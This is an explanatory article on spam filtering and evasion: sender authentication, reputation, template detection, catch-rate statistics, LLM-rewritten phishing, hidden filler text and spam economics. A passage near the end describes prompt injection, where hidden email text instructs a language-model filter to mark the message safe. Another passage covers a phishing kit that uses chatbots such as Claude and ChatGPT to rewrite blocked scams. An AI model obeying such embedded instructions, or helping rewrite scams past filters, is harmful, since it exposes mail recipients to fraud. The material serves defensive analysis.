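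It is hard to judge a sender's reputation by IP address. Several companies often send from one address, and Google warns that the behaviour of any of them affects all the others. A spammer with a botnet can also keep switching to newly hijacked computers. A domain identifies the sender better, but anyone can type any domain into an email's "From" line, so the provider first has to check that the domain is genuine.

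### Authentication

Providers check domains with three standards. Under SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the message came from one of them. Under DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature with a public key that the domain's owner published. SPF usually fails when someone forwards a message through another server, but a DKIM signature survives forwarding if nobody alters the signed parts.

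Neither SPF nor DKIM alone protects the sender's address that the reader sees. SPF checks a return address that mail programs rarely display, and a DKIM signature can come from any domain. A spammer could therefore pass both checks with his own domain and still put a bank's address in the "From" line. A third standard, DMARC, requires the domain in that line to match one that has passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner ask receivers to deliver, quarantine or reject messages that fail.

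Once providers have verified a domain, they can attach a reputation to it, as *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes. Authentication doesn't show that the domain's owner is honest, because a spammer can register a domain and set up all three standards correctly. But his domain won't have a history of wanted mail.

Limits on volume make a new domain less useful to a spammer. Google restricts how much mail it accepts from each domain and each address, and advises senders to start small and grow slowly. If a sender with no history of large mailings suddenly doubles his volume, Gmail may slow his mail down or lower his reputation. A spammer can divide a campaign among many domains and computers, but he then has to obtain them all and gradually increase the volume sent from each.

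### Borrowed reputations

It is often easier to send spam through a service that already has a good reputation. Taylor and colleagues reported that spammers used software to create thousands of free webmail accounts. The spammers paid people to solve the CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep programs out, or tricked visitors to other websites into solving them.

Spammers also hijack existing accounts, which come with the owner's contacts. This helps because Gmail is less likely to treat a message as spam if the sender is in the recipient's address book. In *Botnet Judo*, Pitsillidis, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) examined one day of mail at a busy server in September 2009. About 16% of the messages it classified as spam came from servers with a high reputation, and a single webmail provider sent nearly half of those.

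Webmail providers can do a lot to reduce spam from hijacked accounts. Virus Bulletin's *VB data supports Google's claim to having reduced compromised accounts* (2013) examined streams of mostly legitimate mail. About one in 115 messages from Yahoo was spam, compared with one in 325 from Hotmail and fewer than one in 4,800 from Gmail. Most of the spam came from hijacked accounts. According to SecurityWeek, Google had by then introduced login checks that use more than 120 signals, and said the number of hijacked accounts had fallen by 99.7% since 2011.

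More recently, spammers have turned to business services. Răileanu and Luca (2026), in *VBSpam email security comparative review*, described a fake notice about a suspended Danish domain. The sender put it in a support ticket in Jira, Atlassian's work-tracking service, and Jira emailed it out. The message carried a valid Atlassian signature and came from Amazon's mail servers. Another message came from a Microsoft business account that someone had probably hijacked. It passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and Microsoft's filter rated it unlikely to be spam.

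### Where the links lead

Most spam has to send its reader to a website, so providers also check links against blocklists of known spam sites. Pitsillidis and colleagues cite a study of the Storm botnet in which new domains appeared on a blocklist after an average of 18 minutes.

Spammers respond by linking to a reputable site that forwards the reader to theirs. Pitsillidis and colleagues ran spam from four botnets through a commercial filter at their university. The filter caught all the mail from two botnets by recognizing the links, and all the mail from a third with a general rule for drug advertisements. It caught only 7.5% of the mail from the fourth, Gheg, which sent German drug advertisements with links that went through google.com, a site no filter can block outright. In the hijacked-account message of 2026, the link was inside an attached Word document and led to a page on GitHub,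 a popular site for programmers.

### Matching a message against its campaign

Spammers vary the wording of each copy so that a filter can't catch them by looking for duplicates. In the botnets of the late 2000s, each hijacked computer did this by filling in a template, which had fixed text and gaps for random characters or phrases from a list. Anyone who knew the template could recognize every message made from it.

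Pitsillidis and colleagues worked out the templates from the spam itself. They let botnet software infect computers under their control, intercepted the spam these tried to send, and compared the messages:

1. The program, called Judo, finds pieces of text at least six characters long that occur in every message in the same order. It treats these as the fixed text.
2. It then decides whether the text in each gap comes from a list or is random. Suppose the rarest phrase seen so far makes up a share f of m messages. If the list contained another phrase at least that common, the chance of not having seen it yet would be at most (1/(1 + f))ᵐ. When this falls below 1%, Judo assumes that it has the whole list.
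3. It combines the fixed text, the lists and the random parts into a search pattern that ordinary filters can use.

If a gap has ten equally common phrases, Judo needs about 49 messages to confirm that the list is complete, and about 463 if the gap has a hundred. Short messages whose text came almost entirely from long lists, such as Storm's advertisements for cheap shares, were therefore the hardest to learn.

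In the most realistic test, Judo learned patterns from one infected computer's spam, and the researchers tried them on mail from other computers in the same botnet. With 100 training messages for each new pattern, Judo missed 0.13% of the spam from two botnets and just over 1% from two others. Its patterns matched none of about a million legitimate messages. By contrast, SpamAssassin's Bayesian filter, trained on general spam, gave a spam score of zero to 96% of the messages from another botnet.

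The infected computers sent over 100 messages a minute, so Judo could learn a pattern in about a minute. Michael O'Reirdan, who chaired an industry group against email abuse, said that even one minute was "long enough for a very substantial spam campaign", according to Boing Boing's *Fighting spam with captured botnet hosts* (2010). At the rate recorded in 2010, Cutwail could deliver more than two million messages in that time. A provider can reduce how much spam gets through while the filter learns by holding mail briefly before deciding whether to deliver it. When the researchers held each message until another 500 had arrived, the patterns caught all the spam from two of the botnets but missed 0.9% of the spam from Gheg.

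Judo works only against botnets that someone has captured. Pitsillidis and colleagues also recognized that spammers could easily give every hijacked computer its own template, a problem they left unsolved. A large provider can instead look for campaigns in its own incoming mail. Xie, Yu and colleagues did this in *Spamming Botnets* (2008), using three months of mail sampled from Hotmail, and found 7,721 campaigns sent from 340,050 IP addresses.

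### Making the filter harder to test

The evasion algorithms need a reliable verdict on each test message, so providers try to reveal as little as possible. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting Gmail's spam folder by score, with the most doubtful messages together, so that users could find misfiled mail more easily. They realized this would also help spammers who regularly tested their messages. Adding the scores to email headers had the same drawback.

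Gmail explains some of its rejections with error codes. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* lists codes for messages that failed SPF or came over an unencrypted connection, for example. These codes help honest senders without revealing how the filter treats words. Google also shows senders what share of their mail users report as spam, but only as a daily figure, which is too coarse for testing one word at a time.

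To see whether a message reached the inbox, a spammer needs his own accounts at the provider. CAPTCHAs and limits on how much mail an account can receive make this harder, though hijacked or purchased accounts get around both. Blocking remote images removes the other source of feedback, the web bug that Graham-Cumming used against POPFile. A provider could also fetch every image itself as soon as a message arrives, so that the sender would get the same signal whether or not anyone had read the message.

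Delaying the verdict doesn't slow the sender much. In the corner search for convex filters, the sender can send all the tests for one step at once, so an hour's delay adds seven hours to a seven-step search. Changing the verdict later may confuse the sender more. Microsoft removes some messages from inboxes after delivery, so a test message that reaches the inbox at noon may be gone by one o'clock.

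### The bulk-sender rules

For years, authentication was mostly voluntary. In February 2024, Gmail began requiring it from anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. These senders must use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let readers unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click, and keep spam reports below 0.3%. A domain that reaches the threshold even once is permanently treated as a bulk sender. Yahoo introduced similar rules for Yahoo and AOL accounts at the same time, according to City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*. Marcel Becker of Yahoo told Mailgun, a company that sends email for businesses, that any organization regularly sending mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender, whatever the exact number.

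Microsoft followed on May 5, 2025, with authentication rules for mail to Outlook.com, Hotmail and its other consumer services. The threshold is again 5,000 messages a day. BetaNews' *Microsoft cracks down on bulk email with strict new Outlook rules* (2025) reported that Microsoft would reject mail that broke the rules from the first day. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* describes a milder procedure: such mail first goes to the junk folder, and Microsoft may start rejecting it if the sender doesn't fix the problem.

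Google has enforced its rules more strictly since November 2025, but only some violations lead to rejection. If a message fails SPF or DKIM, Gmail may refuse it or put it in the spam folder. A sender with no DMARC record, no one-click unsubscribe link, or a spam-report rate above 0.3% loses only the right to ask Google for help with delivery problems. However, Google says that any spam-report rate above 0.1% already makes delivery to the inbox less likely. The rules don't apply to mail sent to Google Workspace business accounts.

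Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, which announced the 2024 rules, reports that an earlier requirement for all mail to Gmail to have some form of authentication cut unauthenticated messages by 75%. Under the 2024 rules, Gmail users received 65% fewer such messages, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Google figures reported in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*.

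These are large changes in the amount of unauthenticated mail, which is not the same as spam. A spammer who sets up SPF and DKIM lowers that amount without sending less spam. He can also stay under the threshold by spreading his mail across domains. At 4,000 messages a day from each, he would need 2,500 domains to send 10 million. The rules mainly help by making it harder to impersonate another sender and by giving filters a verified domain to judge.

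Even the protection against impostors is incomplete, because a domain owner can publish a DMARC record without asking receivers to act on messages that fail the check. DMARCguard, which sells monitoring of these records, scanned 5.5 million domains for a 2026 report. It found that 30.4% had a DMARC record, but only 12.8% had a policy to quarantine or reject messages that failed.

### How much spam gets through in 2026

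Google claims in *Email that keeps your private information safe* that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, or about 14 billion a day. If the catch rate were exactly 99.9%, around 14 million a day would still get through. Google already claimed "over 99.9 percent" in 2019, according to CircleID's *Gmail is blocking 100 million more spam messages every day with AI* (2019), so we can't tell from the figure whether the filter has improved since.

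The page gives no false-positive rate. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail ended up in the spam folder and that less than 0.1% of mail in the average inbox was spam. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) misinterprets the second figure, which measures how much of the inbox is spam, as the share of spam blocked. When an inbox has one spam message and 1,000 legitimate ones, the filter has caught 99% of the spam if 100 spam messages arrived and 99.99% if 10,000 did.

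Microsoft (2026) compared its filter with competitors' but did not give an overall catch rate. It reported that when customers added another company's filter on top of its own, the amount of spam caught rose by an average of 0.68% over a year. The extra filters helped most with promotional and bulk mail, where the amount caught rose by 15%. Readers also disagree most about this kind of mail.

The best independent figures come from Virus Bulletin, which tests security products by sending them all the same mail as it arrives. Its May 2026 test used 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate ones and 53 newsletters. The table compares some of the results with those from Răileanu and Luca's test in February.

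| Product | Spam caught, February | Spam caught, May | Ham blocked, February | Ham blocked, May |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.93% | 99.99% | 0% | 0% |
| Bitdefender | 99.98% | 99.98% | 0% | 0% |
| Zoho Mail | 98.03% | 99.39% | 0% | 0% |
| Coro | 92.76% | 99.93% | 0% | 0% |
| Rspamd Premium | 98.48% | 92.96% | 0.47% | 0.17% |
| Rspamd (open source) | 75.20% | 68.01% | 0.47% | 3.31% |

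In May, nine of the eleven products caught more than 99.3% of the spam and blocked no legitimate mail. This supports Google's claim that such rates are possible, though Gmail wasn't among the products in the published results. The best filters were about as good ten years ago, when Bitdefender caught 99.99% of the spam with no false positives in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review March 2016* (2016).

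A score of zero false positives is weaker evidence than it looks, because a filter that wrongly blocks one legitimate message in 400 would still have about a 5% chance of blocking none of the 1,177. The published results may also make the industry look better than it is, because half of the companies chose to keep theirs private. The open-source version of Rspamd did badly in its basic configuration, but it might do better if trained on its owner's mail.

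A catch rate also depends on the mail in the test. Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam comparative review* (2010) cautioned that its figures are meant for comparing products, and that one catching 98% of the spam in the test won't necessarily catch 98% of a customer's spam. The 2026 test also largely avoided disagreements between readers about what counts as spam, because it gave less weight to 28 messages that were merely unwanted and counted a blocked newsletter only a fifth as much as other blocked legitimate mail.

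### What the catch rates leave out

A provider that relies on user reports to count missed spam will overstate its catch rate if some of that spam goes unreported. Suppose a filter blocks 99,900 spam messages and users report another 100 that reached them. The catch rate appears to be 99.9%, but if users report only one missed message in ten, 1,000 got through and the true rate is 99.0%. Taylor and colleagues wrote that many Gmail users rarely or never reported spam, and that a large number hardly ever looked in the spam folder. User reports will therefore also undercount legitimate messages wrongly marked as spam.

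A provider's catch rate is higher if it counts spam that its servers refuse before filtering. Suppose a provider refuses 90 of every 100 spam messages because of the address they came from, and its filter catches nine of the other ten. It can advertise a catch rate of 99% if it counts the refusals, or 90% if it doesn't. Google doesn't explain which method it uses. The difference could be large, since mail servers accepted only 30% of what the Cutwail botnet tried to send in 2010.

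An average catch rate also doesn't show how much spam gets through when a campaign is new. If a filter misses everything in the first ten minutes of a steady, week-long campaign and catches everything after that, its catch rate is 99.9%, but if the spammer stops after ten minutes, its catch rate for that campaign is zero. Cutwail's manual advised keeping mailings short for this reason.

Some spam campaigns are very short. On February 12, 2026, Răileanu and Luca saw messages that looked like a French tourism institute's newsletter but had a few lines of dating spam near the top. Someone had probably broken into the institute's account at Mailjet, a mailing service. The messages carried the institute's valid signature, and the last arrived about five minutes after the first.

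## What have language models changed for senders and filters?

When a filter caught their mail, spammers used to have to write a new message or alter the old one word by word. A large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write and reword on request, can now do the rewriting for a fraction of a cent. Providers can also use LLMs to judge what a message means, but that gives senders new ways to mislead the filter.

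### How much spam is machine-written?

The best measurement is in *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda. The researchers trained detectors to recognize machine-written text and ran them on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the emails sent before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the researchers used those emails to measure how often the detectors mistook human writing for machine writing. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of spam. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks someone senior in a company for a payment.

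The study included only emails that Barracuda had detected, so the estimate doesn't cover spam that got past its filters. If machine-written spam evades filters more easily than other spam, its true share is higher than the estimate.

More recent figures are less reliable. In February 2026 MIT Technology Review was still citing the April 2025 estimate, according to Barracuda (2026). The security-training company KnowBe4 gives a much higher figure, 82.6%. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 56 studies of machine-written phishing, quotes it as the share of phishing emails that showed signs of AI use. (Phishing is fraudulent mail that tries to trick people into giving away passwords or money, or into installing harmful software.) ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* reported that the security company Kaseya has since cited "industry research"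 with a figure of 83%. This may be the same number rounded.

Scammers can also use AI for tasks other than writing messages. In June 2026 Google sued a group that it accused of sending 2.5 million fraudulent text messages in two weeks. Claims Journal's *Scammers Used Gemini AI to Help Build Spam Messages, Google Says* (2026) describes scammers using the chatbot to write code for fake websites, although the headline suggests that it helped with the messages.

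Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) found that machine-written attack emails are more formal than human ones and contain fewer grammatical errors, but press the reader to act just as urgently. Some of the spam was the same message reworded, apparently to test which wording got past filters and attracted clicks. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly using AI to improve their emails, not to change their strategies. The studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed also found that machine-written phishing has more verbs and pronouns, fewer numbers, less punctuation, and sentence lengths closer to those of ordinary business mail.

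A filter could treat machine-like style as evidence of spam, but this works only while legitimate email is less likely to have that style. If language models write half of all spam and a tenth of ham, the style multiplies the odds that a message is spam by five. If they also write half of ham, the style is no evidence of spam. Filters may still be able to detect particular campaigns. Microsoft (2025) analysed a phishing campaign from August 2025 that appeared to use AI, and argued that AI often leaves new traces that help filters detect such attacks.

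### Why rewriting costs less than padding

A spammer who adds good words to a message has to outweigh the incriminating words, while one who rewrites the message removes them. Suppose a linear filter blocks every message that scores above 1, and a spam message scores 6 because it contains twelve words worth 0.5 each. If the good words the spammer can guess are worth −0.1 each, he has to add fifty of them. If he instead replaces nine of the twelve incriminating words with good ones, the score falls to 0.6 without making the message longer.

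People could always reword spam by hand, but it was slow, and automatic word substitution worked badly. When researchers tested both automatic methods on SpamAssassin, the filter passed as legitimate at most 0.4% of the spam altered with a dictionary, but up to 73.7% of the spam reworded by a language model. Dictionary substitution changes only words that have a listed synonym and leaves the phrases and sentence structure alone, while a language model can restate the whole offer in the vocabulary of an ordinary business letter.

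The rewriting cost 0.17 cents per email. At that price, a spammer with ten million addresses could buy 10,000 versions for $17 and send each one to a thousand addresses. If the filter learns the new wording, the spammer can buy another 10,000 versions.

Language models also weaken an objection to the evasion theorems, that senders can't easily turn a list of feature values back into readable text. A language model can write an advertisement that avoids some words and includes others. It can't produce every combination of features, but a spammer needs only one that gets past the filter.

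The model can also write a separate message for each recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 participants, in which the researchers automatically searched the web for each person's email address and generated a message from what they found. Almost three times as many people clicked as with generic phishing written by either a person or a model. Personalized messages also share much less text than copies of one template, which makes campaigns harder for a provider to detect.

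### Which filters held?

Other experiments have tested more filters, with mixed results. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray, 2025) reports that Afane and colleagues found detection fell substantially when a language model rephrased phishing emails. They tested Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin, the commercial filter Proofpoint and several older word-counting classifiers.

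Chen and colleagues used Afane's rewriting method in a larger comparison of ten detectors, five from academic research and five from industry. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error in one number. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses at random scores about 0. The table shows five of the ten. The last two columns use the same 1,600 phishing messages, altered in different ways.

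| Detector | Human-written mail | All machine-written mail | Mostly synonyms replaced | Freely rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet (academic) | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| ScamLLM (academic) | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

Nine of the ten detectors did worse on machine-written mail than on human-written mail. The exception, Phishing Email Agent, was poor on both. SecureNet did well when words were replaced with synonyms, but not when the text was freely rewritten. ScamLLM did no better than guessing on freely rewritten text.

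SpamAssassin, by contrast, did almost as well on freely rewritten phishing as on human-written phishing, which conflicts with the 73.7% result. The two tests used different mail, and Chen and colleagues didn't train any detector on theirs, so SpamAssassin may have relied more on its fixed rules than on learned word weights. The scores also depend on the legitimate mail in each test, and the detectors couldn't use many of the signals a working mail provider has.

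Detection rates also varied with the model that wrote the phishing messages. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of those written by a DeepSeek model. A detector based on writing style caught 87.8% of them, but its overall score was no better than SecureNet's, so it must have flagged a lot of legitimate mail.

That style detector, which uses 60 measures such as the number of commands and first-person pronouns, had looked far more promising in its developers' own test. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports an accuracy of 96%. But researchers at Teesside University acknowledged that the test covered only 63 emails and one language model, GPT-4. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, which used phishing emails from six different models, the detector never scored above 0.24.

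To see why detectors missed messages, Chen and colleagues compared phishing that both SecureNet and the best industrial detector caught with phishing that only SecureNet caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages that the industrial detector missed, and requests to log in or submit information were also rarer. A conversational tone made no significant difference. Language models also made other signs of phishing less useful. In human-written mail, phishing contained more persuasive appeals, such as appeals to authority, than legitimate mail did. Most of that difference disappeared in machine-written mail because the models made legitimate messages more persuasive too.

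Some security companies therefore want filters to judge what a sender is trying to get the reader to do. Proofpoint promotes this approach in The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). Chen and colleagues recommend something similar, but their results suggest this could be hard, because the messages that got through tended to state their requests less openly.

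Toth and colleagues cite an experiment by Pajola and colleagues in which word-based classifiers trained on older collections of mail lost up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on machine-written mail. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about word-based filters in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They corrected misspellings and separated run-together words before classifying each message, and reported that their filters also resisted phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama.

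The filter's overall accuracy was 94.26% on 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails. That figure and the reported F-measure imply that it caught about 93% of the phishing but also flagged about 5.5% of the legitimate mail, which is far too much for an inbox. The legitimate emails all dated from 2002 or earlier and the phishing from 2015 or later, so the filter may also have learned to tell old mail from new. Spelling correction helps against disguised words but not against a fluent rewrite, which has no misspellings.

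### A kit that rewrites what the filter blocks

In November 2026 the security company Varonis drew attention to a $6,000 phishing kit called TheMailer. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* that the kit tests scam emails against spam filters and automatically rewrites blocked emails until they get through. It also removes patterns typical of machine writing. Buyers run it on their own servers and can connect it to any of six chatbots, including Claude and ChatGPT.

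Earlier kits offered parts of this. InboxPrime AI, described by Abnormal AI, checks a draft for common spam-filter triggers and suggests corrections. Varonis' *SpamGPT* describes a $5,000 kit that lets one person do work that used to take a team of skilled developers. Cutwail's operators were already checking templates with SpamAssassin in 2010, but the customer had to rewrite them.

TheMailer, like the searches in the evasion theorems, uses a filter's verdicts to decide what to try next. But this isn't near-optimal evasion, because the kit stops at the first version that gets through and isn't guaranteed to find one. In return, its user doesn't need to know the filter's features or whether the filter is convex.

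It may also need far fewer tests. If each rewrite had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the kit would need 100 attempts on average. At the 73.7% success rate from the SpamAssassin experiment, it would need 1.4. Lowd and Meek's dictionary search took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes, though it was looking for the smallest change that would get a message through.

Real attempts aren't independent, because all the versions share features such as a link or the sender's domain. If a provider blocks a message for one of those, rewording it won't help. A sender who tests against a filter on his own server, as Cutwail's operators did, gets only a rough guide to what Gmail or Outlook will do.

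If a provider filters mail with a publicly available language model, a sender can rent the same model and rewrite his message until the model accepts it. He won't know the provider's exact instructions to the model or what other evidence the provider uses, but he starts with a much better copy of the filter than a Cutwail customer had.

### How good are language models at filtering?

In an early test, how well a chatbot detected phishing depended heavily on the question it was asked. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) gave several chatbots 20 emails each. The best chatbot, an early version of Claude, recognized the malicious purpose of only one of the four phishing emails written by GPT when asked about their intent, but it recognized all four when asked how suspicious they were. The sample was small, with only four emails of each kind. Prompting a filter to look for suspicious emails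 may also make it flag more legitimate ones.

Toth and colleagues ran a much larger test with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5. They started with 3,300 emails and had a language model write six variants of each, which made 23,100 emails including the originals. The two models sorted these into phishing, spam and legitimate mail, without any training on the collection.

Gemini let very little phishing through. Given only the subject and text, it classified 33 phishing emails as legitimate, and this fell to 13 when it was also given the sender, links and attachment names. But it flagged 398 legitimate emails as phishing, or about 5% of the legitimate mail. The extra information reduced this to 215, or nearly 3%. Qwen flagged only 29 legitimate emails as phishing but classified 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate. By comparison, most of the commercial filters in Virus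 Bulletin's May 2026 test blocked none of 1,177 legitimate messages.

Both models did badly on ordinary spam. Gemini recognized only 29% of it and classified most of the rest as legitimate. This is partly because people disagree about what counts as spam, and a model without information about the recipient can't determine whether an advertisement is welcome. Recognition fell to 25% when Gemini was given the senders and links, perhaps because the researchers allowed the spam variants to use real companies' domains.

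Some of the labels were also wrong. Gemini kept classifying one email labeled "phishing" as not phishing, and the researchers found that it was a genuine inquiry from a scientist at MIT Lincoln Laboratory.

Gemini's accuracy was up to two percentage points higher on the reworded variants than on the originals, while Qwen's was lower. Gemini's result is the best sign so far that a strong language model can withstand the rewriting that defeats word-based filters. However, the variants differed in length and in the companies they named, and they weren't designed to evade the filter. A kit that kept rewriting a message until Gemini let it through would be a harder test.

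Cost is another obstacle. A sender pays once for each version of a message, but a provider has to classify every copy. If classifying a message cost the same 0.17 cents as rewriting one, checking the 14 billion spam messages that Gmail blocks each day would cost about $24 million a day. Classification should cost less, because the model only has to return a short verdict, and prices keep falling. A provider can also use cheaper filters for the easy cases. If that left 1% of messages for the language model, the same price per message would come to $240,000 a day.

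Senders may be trying to take advantage of this. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, examined a phishing email with an unusually large attachment and suggested that its size might be connected to the growing use of AI in email security. A very large file takes more computation to analyse and may exceed what a model can read at once.

### Text that only the filter reads

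A language model can be misled by text that the recipient never sees. Barracuda reported in *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) that it had detected more than a million such phishing emails since April. The reader saw an urgent offer of expiring rewards, points or gift cards. The same email also contained hidden random stories, chatty remarks or project notes, full of harmless words such as "puppy", "training" and "book". The emails came from hacked websites or lookalike domains with working DKIM signatures, so they could pass that authentication check.

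Spammers were already hiding good words in white text on a white background in 2003. A filter that uses a language model doesn't add up word weights, but hidden text can still change how it classifies the message's overall purpose. Barracuda gives the example of a dangerous 20-word link inside a 400-word invisible story, where the link is less than 5% of the text. Language models also let spammers produce this filler with almost no effort and put a different story in every email.

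The senders hid the text with several formatting instructions, so that it stayed hidden even if a mail program ignored one of them. One instruction cropped the text out of view, another reduced its height to zero, and a third moved it far off the screen. The senders also used the old trick of putting invisible text in the middle of suspicious phrases, such as "Your password expired".

Barracuda, which sells protection against the technique, caught the million emails but didn't report how many others got through or how often such emails deceived a language model. The emails show that senders use the technique on a large scale, but not how well it works.

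Hidden text can also give a language model instructions, an attack called prompt injection. The model receives both the provider's instructions and the email as text, and may follow a sentence in the email instructing it to classify the message as safe. A word-based filter can't follow instructions, so this attack doesn't work on it. The filler in Barracuda's examples contained no such instructions, but Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, warned of phishing aimed at the AI assistants that people use to handle their mail.

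The obvious remedy is to classify only what the recipient will see. In *Million Email Phishing Campaign Uses Text Salting* (Underhill, 2026), Barracuda analyst Pranati Sethy says that defences should "focus on the message the recipient sees". Spam researchers recommended this "eye space" approach in 2003. The filter displays the email as a mail program would, extracts the visible text and passes only that to the language model. It can also compare the visible text with the code, since a large difference is suspicious. Cisco Talos, the network company's security research group, found hidden content far more often in spam and other malicious email than in legitimate mail.

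Hidden content doesn't prove that an email is spam, because legitimate newsletters often hide a line of preview text, or include separate layouts for phones and computers and show only one. A filter that blocked every email with hidden text would block many legitimate newsletters. Mail programs also display the same code differently, so the provider may not know exactly what each reader will see.

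Other tricks don't depend on formatting. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) describes a campaign that sent up to 2.37 million emails on a weekday. It split financial words with invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every character. A filter that only removes hidden formatting will keep these characters. It has to delete them separately or read the message from a screenshot, which takes more computing.

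Visible text can mislead even a filter that sees exactly what the reader sees. A sender can put a friendly story, or an instruction to the filter, in small print below the advertisement, where few readers will look. The sender can also write a short, polite note and put the sales pitch on a linked page.

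## If some spam always gets through, can it be made unprofitable?

A filter that blocks 99.9% of a billion spam messages still delivers a million of them. Whether the sender profits depends on how many readers buy and how much the mailing cost. Advertising spam has earned so little per message that higher costs can wipe out the profit. Cutting off card payments also badly hurt some sellers. Fraud is much harder to make unprofitable, because the money taken from one victim can cover the cost of an entire campaign.

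### The sender's sums

The sender's profit is

profit = N · (d · r · m − c) − F

where N is the number of messages he sends, d the share that reaches readers, r the share of those readers who buy, m his margin on each sale and c the cost of sending one message. F covers costs that don't depend on N, such as building a website.

Suppose the filter lets through 0.1% of a spammer's messages, one reader in 10,000 buys, and each sale earns him $50. Every million messages he sends then bring in $5. If sending a million costs 20 cents, a billion messages earn him a profit of $4,800 before fixed costs. A filter ten times better, which lets through only 0.01%, cuts that profit to $300.

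The spammer can get back to $4,800 by sending 16 billion messages, but only because each message still brings in slightly more than it costs. If sending a million messages cost $1, the better filter would turn a profit of $4,000 into a loss of $500, and sending more would only increase the loss. He would instead have to find readers who were more likely to buy. If one in 1,000 readers bought, each million messages would bring in $5 again.

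### 350 million messages and 28 sales

In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured these quantities from inside the Storm botnet. Storm's master servers sent instructions through intermediate computers, called proxies, to the hijacked machines that mailed the spam. The researchers let Storm infect eight machines under their control, which it used as proxies. As instructions passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the spammers' links with links to their own copies of the advertised websites.

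The copied pharmacy had a working shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error page. The researchers counted each click as a sale, although they couldn't know whether the customer would have paid. They also copied a fake postcard site that Storm used to spread itself, and replaced its malicious program with a harmless one that reported back when someone ran it. Nobody received extra spam because of the experiment.

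| Stage | Pharmacy | Fake postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the site | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Purchases attempted, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The 28 purchases, all but one for "male-enhancement" products, would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers' proxies handled only about 1.5% of the botnet, so they estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in $9,500 on each active day, or about $3.5 million a year if it ran every day. The spammer would probably have had to split this revenue equally with the company behind the shop.

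His half comes to about $4 per million messages, while the going rate for sending spam was just under $80 per million. An advertiser paying that rate would have lost a great deal of money, so Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's owners were the advertisers themselves. The researchers were encouraged that profit margins might be thin enough for new defences to hurt the spammers.

Good filters already kept nearly all of this campaign's messages out of some inboxes. In test accounts, fewer than 7 in 100,000 pharmacy messages reached a Gmail inbox, and none reached a Hotmail one. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, only about 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and recipients would have had to click on nearly half of them to account for the visits. Most visitors must therefore have had weaker filters or looked in their spam folders. Storm would have lost very little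 if Gmail's filter had improved, but it could have lost most of its customers if the worst-protected users had been given an ordinary filter.

Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, and Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. The postcard results support that warning, since one message in 265,000 led someone to run the program, compared with one purchase per 12 million pharmacy messages.

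### Cutting off the payments

A shop that sells to the public needs a bank to collect card payments. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced how shops advertised by spam collect theirs. They gathered nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam in 2010, identified shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and counterfeit software, and placed over 100 orders. One Viagra advertisement led to a domain registered in Russia, a web server in Brazil and a payment page in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

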